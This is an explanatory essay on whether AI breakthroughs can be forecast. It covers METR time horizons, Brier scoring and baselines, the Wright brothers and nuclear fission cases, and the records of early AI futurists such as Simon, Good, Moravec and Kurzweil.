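# Can anyone forecast when AI breakthroughs will come? The records of futurists, skeptics and forecasters, and how to weigh them

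## What it means to call the timing of a breakthrough

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Company leaders, academic researchers, professional forecasters and many bloggers publish such forecasts. Most of these people work outside the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Can these outsiders predict when a breakthrough will come, and how would anyone else know whether they can?

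In 2026, the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which reports every five years, concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would now stand (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Those few may have known something, but when thousands of people name dates, some will be right by luck. Telling the two apart requires some defined terms and a little arithmetic.

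### Direction and timing, capability and adoption

A direction call is a prediction that something will eventually happen, or by what route, without a date. "Machines will one day prove theorems that have defeated mathematicians" is a direction call. Adding "by the end of 2030, with a probability of 30%" makes it a timing call. A timing call can be a date, a range or a probability by a date, but it must be made in advance and specify the event. Direction calls can be insightful, and sometimes they are the harder intellectual achievement. But an open-ended one can hardly fail, because its author can always ask for more time, and it doesn't much help someone decide whether to prepare this year or in twenty years.

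A forecast has to define the event as carefully as the date. A capability exists as soon as one system somewhere can do the thing, quite possibly inside the company that built it. Adoption comes when people put that system to work, which also depends on price, law, trust and habit. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one of a series of surveys of AI researchers, therefore came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The gap between the two can be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that productivity gains in American factories trailed electrification by two to four decades. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When a model from the AI company Anthropic set a record on long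 software tasks in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

### AGI, HLMI and the people who can see inside

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. This definition works in conversation but is too loose to settle a bet. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses a definition with four conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes as both too strict and too lenient. The definition requires general robotic abilities, even though a system could do most office work remotely without them. But it doesn't require working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most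 remote jobs.

The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used the same term for something much weaker, machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom had coined the term to avoid loaded words like "singularity", but one expert could not say what a typical human was, and they later thought they should perhaps have specified "most". Differences in wording like these move forecast dates by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest AI Impacts round, conducted in late 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by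 2098.

Forecasters also differ in what they can see. An insider has access to a leading developer's unpublished results and plans; an outsider does not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, crossed that line between August and October 2026, when it examined internal data at Anthropic. Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the recent speed-up in its progress at 1.7 times. With unreleased models in the data, METR got 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, which left outside readers with a conclusion and only part of the grounds for it. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,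 AI building better AI.)

### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Most benchmarks give a percentage, which is awkward for forecasting because it can't go above 100. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. In principle, it has no upper limit.

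METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI system on each task six times, then fits a curve for the chance of success against human time. With $t$ for the time a person needs, $h$ for the horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve, that chance is

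$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve is at 80%.

People often misread this number. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long a model can run by itself. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

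Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If that trend held and the results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month. This is about as clear a timing call as the field has, but the measure has flaws. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that the difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Estimates of the longest horizons are also very noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting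 harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The tasks also leave out work that isn't self-contained or that a program can't check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research work in October, up from 23% in March. That is quick progress, but the success rate is much lower than the METR chart might lead one to expect. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The exponential gains continued on checkable work, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon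 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of "AI that can do research" might count as right if judged by the checkable work and wrong if judged by the AI-designed evaluations.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, one must first resolve the question, which means settling it by a stated rule once the outcome is known. "Will AI be much better at coding by the end of 2026?" has no such rule. A question that nearly has one is "Will METR report a 50% horizon above 24 hours for a public model by December 31, 2026?", though a careful question writer would add what happens if METR declines to publish a number. That could well happen, since METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

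The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

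Averaged over many questions, the rule rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is $c$ and the forecaster says $p$. The expected cost is

$$c(1-p)^2 + (1-c)p^2 = c(1-c) + (p-c)^2.$$

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when $p = c$. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09 per question, compared with 0.11 for one who says 25% and 0.25 for one who says 50%.

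A single question can easily rank forecasters in the wrong order. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, and when it does, the forecaster who had the chance exactly right gets a penalty of 0.81 and looks the worst of the three. One spectacular hit or embarrassing miss is therefore poor evidence of a person's forecasting skill.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About a tenth of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen. Calibration is desirable but easy to achieve. If 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives 50% to 50 questions, of which 25 resolve "yes", and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but scores 0.17, because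 they knew enough to separate the likelier events from the less likely ones.

### Baselines

A forecaster's score means little until we compare it with a baseline, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. The "no change" baseline assumes that next year will look like this year, so it is easy to beat in a field that moves this fast. The "trend continues" baseline, which extends the recent trend line, is hard to beat. It can also produce different forecasts, because someone has to choose which line to extend.

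In mid-January 2026, for example, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast where it would stand at the end of the year. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 16 hours, and doubling every four months, the pace in Newsroom America's account, would bring it to about 40. Cotra reckoned that the trend implied a little under 20 hours and deliberately forecast somewhat more, with a median of 24 and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra, who knew the measure well, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had an enormous error range, so the size of the miss was uncertain.

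Larger groups may rely even more on extending the trend line. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and 3 for the public. Extending the old seven-month doubling from April to December gives about 3.4 hours, close to all three medians, however the respondents arrived at them. The four-month doubling gives more than 6 hours.

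### The median is not the most likely date

Forecasts of AGI usually reach the public as one year, which can be either the most likely year or the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spread the other half thinly over all later years, with some of it on "never". The most likely year in this forecast is 2028, but the median is the end of 2031.

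Now suppose 2028 ends without AGI. A critic who remembers "2028" will record a failure, but the forecaster gave that outcome a 75% chance and receives a penalty of only 0.06. The gap appears whenever a forecast puts much of the probability in the early years and spreads the rest over a long later period, which is natural for an event that might come soon or take very long. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Summarizing this as "forecasters expect AGI in 2033" leaves out the one-in-four chance of a much earlier date and the even chance of a later one or none.

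### Why AGI dates resist scoring

Most of these methods don't work for AGI itself, because people don't agree on what would count as AGI, and they may still disagree once the systems exist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, who all answered under the same stated definition of AGI. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

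AGI also arrives at most once. A weather forecaster gets a new question every day, but an AGI forecaster has only one event to predict, perhaps with several deadlines whose outcomes are not independent. Most of those deadlines have not passed yet, which is why Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The forecasts that have come due are also a biased sample, because early dates expire first. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that expected it too soon can fail, so a skeptic who said "not before 2060" cannot yet have been wrong. When it arrives, every forecast of a later date will fail at once. A tally taken before then will make the skeptics look better for reasons that have little to do with skill.

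The evidence therefore has to come from intermediate events such as benchmark scores, contest results, proofs of named theorems and time horizons. There are plenty of these, all dated, and outsiders can check many of them. But skill at predicting them may not carry over to what people care about. When OpenAI published a chart of how well successive models predict text, which researchers can track from model to model, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale (quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That may be a little strong, but extending a curve takes a different skill from predicting what a model at a given point on it will suddenly be able to do, and a breakthrough is usually a sudden new ability of this kind.

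In each case that follows, someone publicly recorded a date, a range or a probability beforehand, and it can now be checked at least partly against events. The cases include futurists, skeptics, researchers, tournament forecasters and company leaders, so that early and late dates are held to the same test.

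## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

People who argue that nobody can date a breakthrough in advance usually cite the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. In both stories, eminent people dismissed the technology shortly before it worked, and some of the doubters went on to build it. People have blurred the details in retelling these stories, and a few of those details change what the stories can prove.

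### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, took their second glider to Kitty Hawk on the North Carolina coast. It produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the wrong way when Wilbur tried to turn. On the way home Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for a very long time.

Sources disagree about how long Wilbur Wright said it would take people to fly. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on November 5, 1908, Wilbur admitted to having said fifty years. Great Aviation Quotes and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* print slightly different wordings of the speech, but both give that number. The figure of a thousand years comes from Fred Kelly's biography, published in 1943, three decades after Wilbur's death. Kelly gave it as a paraphrase, but Time later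 printed it as Wilbur's direct words. A critique on the website of the broadcaster WTTW accuses Kelly of writing to please Orville. Orville was there and may have remembered correctly, and some accounts have Wilbur saying a thousand first and fifty afterwards. Only the fifty-year figure comes from Wilbur himself, and he was recalling a remark he had made seven years earlier.

The remark came at a low point and rested partly on bad data, because the brothers had relied on published tables of air pressure that contained serious errors. That autumn they tested more than 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and drew up their own tables, so Wilbur's forecast was out of date within four months. Their 1902 glider made over a thousand flights and could have flown on about half the power that any earlier glider needed. They flew with an engine on December 17, 1903, according to the FAA's *A Legacy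 of Greatness*. Hardly anyone else could have known that the forecast was out of date, because the brothers shared their tables with only a few people. Lienhard, of the University of Houston, describes them as working out of sight of an aeronautics journal that was covering the field eagerly in January 1903.

In 1903 the public could see Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failing at powered flight. A front-page New York Times report of October 8 called his machine a fiasco. In an editorial the next day, quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, the paper argued that if evolution needed a thousand years to fit a bird with rudimentary wings for flight, mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days after that editorial. A week before their flight, a second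 editorial advised Langley to stop wasting time and money, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011).

The million-year estimate was a joke at Langley's expense and hardly counts as a forecast. Its writer knew nothing about the state of the art beyond one failed project, and generalized from it to everyone. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more serious case, but limited it to "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" (reprinted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*). He therefore didn't rule out flight using something discovered the next year. Newcomb's readers seem to have missed this limit. *They Wouldn't Believe* describes how his authority helped Americans dismiss reports of the flights after they had happened.

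### Moonshine and ten percent

By 1933 physicists had been arguing for thirty years over whether anyone could put the energy inside atoms to use. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their statements. That September Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, declared that anyone who thought we could do it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. People who quote him tend to leave out the qualification that made his statement true. Rutherford's laboratory could split lithium by firing protons at it. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in a hundred million caused one. With protons of one million electronvolts, the beam therefore used nearly six million times as much energy as the reactions released.

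The remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, so he looked for a way around it. He realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going without a beam. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones, one neutron becomes $k^n$ after $n$ steps. With $k=2$, there are about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty. With $k$ below 1, the reaction dies out.

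Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Beryllium and indium both failed. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that the uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly cancelled the withdrawal. The person who had thought longest about chain reactions had given up on them just as fission was discovered. Fission could also have been discovered sooner. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium in the mid-1930s and appeared to have made new, heavier elements, and *On the belated discovery of fission*, in Physics Today, treats the timing of the discovery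 as one of history's great what-ifs.

Fermi's doubts are better known. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction, and the physicist Isidor Rabi took the message to Fermi, then at Columbia University. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When pressed to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction, and put the probability at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

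Fermi had a physical argument for his "Nuts!" According to Physics Today, he thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* asks what physical argument could have justified his reaction and suggests that the idea may just have felt crazy. At the end of January, nobody knew whether a splitting nucleus released any extra neutrons, as a physicist recalls in an interview for Web of Stories. Szilard and Walter Zinn did the experiment on March 3 and saw the neutrons in an afternoon.

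Fermi's 10 percent was an undated probability about physics, and a single miss of that kind is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Within months, Fermi and Szilard were wrong in the opposite direction. They believed they had shown that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting colleague, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake.

In July Szilard worked out that graphite looked much better than water. The warning to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed, dated August 2, 1939, gave no year for a bomb. The first bomb test came six years later. Szilard could not have predicted that timing from physics alone, because much depended on money and officials. He recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. A government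 committee had promised $6,000 for graphite and materials but was slow to pay. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved its group of scientific advisers because he feared a congressional investigation if the project failed. By Szilard's account, the work then stopped for another six months. Fermi's reactor first ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942.

### The argument from peak knowledge

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized from these cases to warn against waiting for an agreed sign that AGI is near. The essay opens with an experiment on people sitting in a room filling with smoke.

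Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough needs only one successful team, so its date depends on the best knowledge anywhere in the field. Almost everyone else, including most researchers, knows less than that team. They judge how far off the breakthrough is by how hard the problem looks to them, and it may look just as hard two years before as fifty years before. They also judge by present tools, which can improve quickly. He reckoned that a student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier. Even the people with the best knowledge misjudge the timing, as Wilbur Wright and Fermi did. So "I can't see how anyone would do this" is weak evidence that nobody soon will. Yudkowsky concluded that people can rarely time a breakthrough with confidence more than a year or two ahead, and that if a few can, nobody else knows to listen to them.

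Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the question in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it can be an "easy call" that a technology is possible and will matter, but that exactly when it will arrive is a "hard call", which they decline to make. They point to Szilard's undated warning and to the jumps in the Metaculus crowd's date for AGI, and insist that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away.

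Leo Szilard's forecast that atomic energy could be released looks easy now because we know it came true, but prominent physicists doubted it at the time. Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, according to a newspaper headline. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Even Szilard abandoned the idea for a few weeks.

### How much can two cases prove?

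Sarah Constantin, who thought AI was probably further off than Yudkowsky did, replied publicly to the essay. Constantin accepted that a secret laboratory might already have a powerful AI without any sign of it in the published literature, but objected that this reasoning was not probabilistic enough, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. Constantin later said that the two did not really disagree about the lack of an agreed alarm.

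Bayes' rule shows what the disagreement turns on:

$$\frac{P(\text{near}\mid\text{no sign})}{P(\text{far}\mid\text{no sign})}=\frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})}\times\frac{P(\text{no sign}\mid\text{near})}{P(\text{no sign}\mid\text{far})}.$$

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is near, and a 95% chance of seeing no sign of it if it is far off. If the leading teams publish freely, so that there is only a 30% chance of seeing no sign when the breakthrough is near, then seeing none should lower the outsider's estimate to about 7%. If the teams are secretive and that chance is 90%, the estimate barely falls, to 19%. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on how much the leading teams hide, which varies by field and year.

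The fission case includes both open publication and secrecy. In January 1939 the decisive news was in the newspapers within days. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read it while having a haircut and rushed out of the barbershop. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, then saw the measurements and was soon talking about bombs, as Badash and colleagues relate. An attentive outsider could also have followed the news and changed their mind. After American physicists began to withhold results in 1940, outsiders had much less information.

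Another reply to Yudkowsky's essay used a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, and that estimate is not a mistake even if the next roll is a 1. If Wilbur's "fifty years" is read the same way, as a 2% chance each year, the chance of flight within two years was $1-0.98^2$, or about 4%. (Taken literally, "not for fifty years" was a much stronger claim, and it was wrong.) If people made a hundred such probabilistic forecasts, all well judged and each about a different technology, about four of the technologies would still arrive within two years, and those four are the ones that essays cite as breakthroughs nobody saw coming.

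The main weakness of the argument is that flight and fission became famous partly because they surprised people, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky granted that people had also said "decades away" when flight really was decades away. There was also plenty of premature optimism, though it gets less attention. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall high hopes between 1885 and 1900 that the age of flying was at hand. Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and the glider pioneers Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their experiments. On atomic energy, a headline in January 1933 announced that science was ready to harness a vast force, almost six years before anyone knew that uranium could split.

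The statements about atomic energy before 1939 are also a poor test of timing, because hardly any named a date. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane came close in 1924, when he wrongly predicted that atomic energy would come after travel to the moon. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it was inevitable, but might come soon or in a century. The most useful statement was a conditional one by the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them, "one is all set." He had identified the sign to watch for, which Szilard and Zinn saw five years later. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that nobody in 1934 knew to pick Landau's remark out from the others.

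Progress in some technologies has been much easier to forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extended a few years of data on the number of components on a chip and forecast yearly doubling for another decade, which roughly held. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested such trends more widely in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). For 53 technologies, they extended the cost trend using only data available at some past date, then compared the forecast with actual costs. The errors grew with time about as their statistical model predicted, so a forecaster could have estimated in advance how large the error was likely to be. But a product has a cost trend only once it exists, so nobody could have used this method in 1901 to forecast powered flight.

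Even so, the first flight and the first reactor each came at the end of a series of measurements. By late 1902 the Wrights had a glider they could control and reliable figures for the lift and power they needed. Before the Chicago reactor, Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite. Yudkowsky accepted that by the last three months Fermi could see how to do it. People with access to those results could probably have predicted the date of the final step quite well, though the same people had been badly wrong a few years earlier. Inside knowledge was not enough to predict these breakthroughs years ahead, but that does not show that forecasting is impossible.

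Narrow questions over short periods also seem more manageable. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best systems then scored 50 to 60%. A surprise advance came within months but fell short of 80%, and the forecast still held when Yudkowsky published the essay, with a year left to run.

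## Futurists who named a year

Many of the first people to predict when AI would arrive were building it. In the 1950s and 1960s, a small group of researchers knew the state of the art better than anyone else, and several of them published forecasts. If inside knowledge were enough to predict when a breakthrough will come, these forecasts should have been accurate.

### Herbert Simon's ten years

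In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a speech he had written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would write music that critics took seriously. His fourth prediction was about theories in psychology. The speech, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, shows why such predictions seemed reasonable. Simon and Newell's own program could already prove theorems, another computer played decent checkers, and one at the University of Illinois composed music.

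IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would do it, but it took forty years instead of the ten they predicted.

Many early AI researchers thought that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy Project, gives this belief as one reason for their optimism. The belief was false. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was no closer to doing a secretary's job than a pocket calculator was. Even someone who had correctly forecast that year would have learned very little about when AGI would arrive.

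Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, which gives a deadline of 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. It failed either way. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in this forecast, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage determines who does a job, not who is able to do it. Simon kept the two apart, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", and the technological claim was as sweeping as it sounds. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was attacking this optimism by 1965.)

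### Minsky and Good

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is his best-known forecast, but Minsky vehemently denied having made it. Muehlhauser points out errors in the article that make his denial easier to believe. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot hurrying from office to office when the real one could barely manage a straight corridor. It seems fairer to judge Minsky by what he wrote in 1967, that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. That forecast was also wrong, but by a smaller margin.

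The mathematician I. J. Good stated his forecasts more carefully. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines and science would take off. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in the space of eight years, and the new range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

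These men were not typical of their field. Most early AI papers gave no dates, so the famous forecasts from that period represent only the researchers who chose to make them. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of more than sixty British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. It had not arrived by 2022, so only the most cautious group was right.

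### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a much larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

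They expected poor results, because experts tend to do well on tasks that give quick feedback, and most people who forecast AGI get none.

In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about the field. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of it, which gave the joke little support. They found more support for the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They concluded that expert forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 forecasts that had already failed.

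Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. They had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without giving reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups. The share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

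Predictions differed widely between groups. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2030 for futurists, 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the rest. The groups are small, with only six people each in the first and last. The forecasts are not independent either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews.

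A gap between two groups' predictions doesn't show which group knows more. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it, so its members would lean towards early dates even if they had no special knowledge. People also seem to give earlier dates when they volunteer them than when surveyed. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

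The resemblance to failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasts of a short wait fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005 the ten-year forecasts from 1980 and 1990 have failed, along with the twenty-year forecasts from 1980. Ten-year forecasts make up two thirds of the failures but only a third of the total, even though people forecast the same way each time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a similar example to show that if the failures look like the whole collection, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones. The oldest forecasts were unusually optimistic. All six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$).

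The finding that forecasters tend to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead still holds. It may mean that they learn nothing as the years go by. But always naming a date equally far off can also be reasonable. When someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a particular number comes up, the expected wait stays the same after every failed roll. Telling the two explanations apart requires following individual forecasters to see whether they keep moving the date.

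### Reading a date off a computing trend

Many of the forecasts in the collection rested on little more than a feeling. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had a method. He estimated how much computing the human brain does, looked at how fast computers were improving, and worked out when they would catch up. If the brain does $R$ operations per second, today's computers do $A$, and computing power doubles every $d$ years, the wait in years is

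$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{R}{A}.$$

If computers need to become a thousand times more powerful to match the brain, and their power doubles every two years, the wait is about 20 years. Even if the brain does a hundred times more computing than expected, the wait grows by only 13 years. Errors about the speed of progress matter more because they multiply the entire wait. If computing power doubles every three years instead of two, 20 years becomes 30.

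In 1988 Moravec used this reasoning to predict humanlike machines by around 2010. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power in this way. Computers kept getting faster, but there were no humanlike machines in 2010.

The calculation gives the year when computers will be fast enough for AGI, but AGI will arrive then only if somebody also knows what to run on them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", progress that comes from money and steady work, and "insight". They thought people could forecast grind fairly well. As an example of insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved, and asked how anyone would begin to estimate how long a proof would take. A forecast based on computing trends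 needs a separate argument that the remaining work is grind, and they found that forecasters often left it out.

### Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea from computers to technology in general, which he expected to improve exponentially. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person. He has kept that date, which was once far earlier than most people's, but in February 2026 the median forecast for AGI among Metaculus users was only four years after his. Chatbots can already pass for people in short text conversations, so whether Kurzweil is right may depend on how long the test lasts and how suspicious the judge is.

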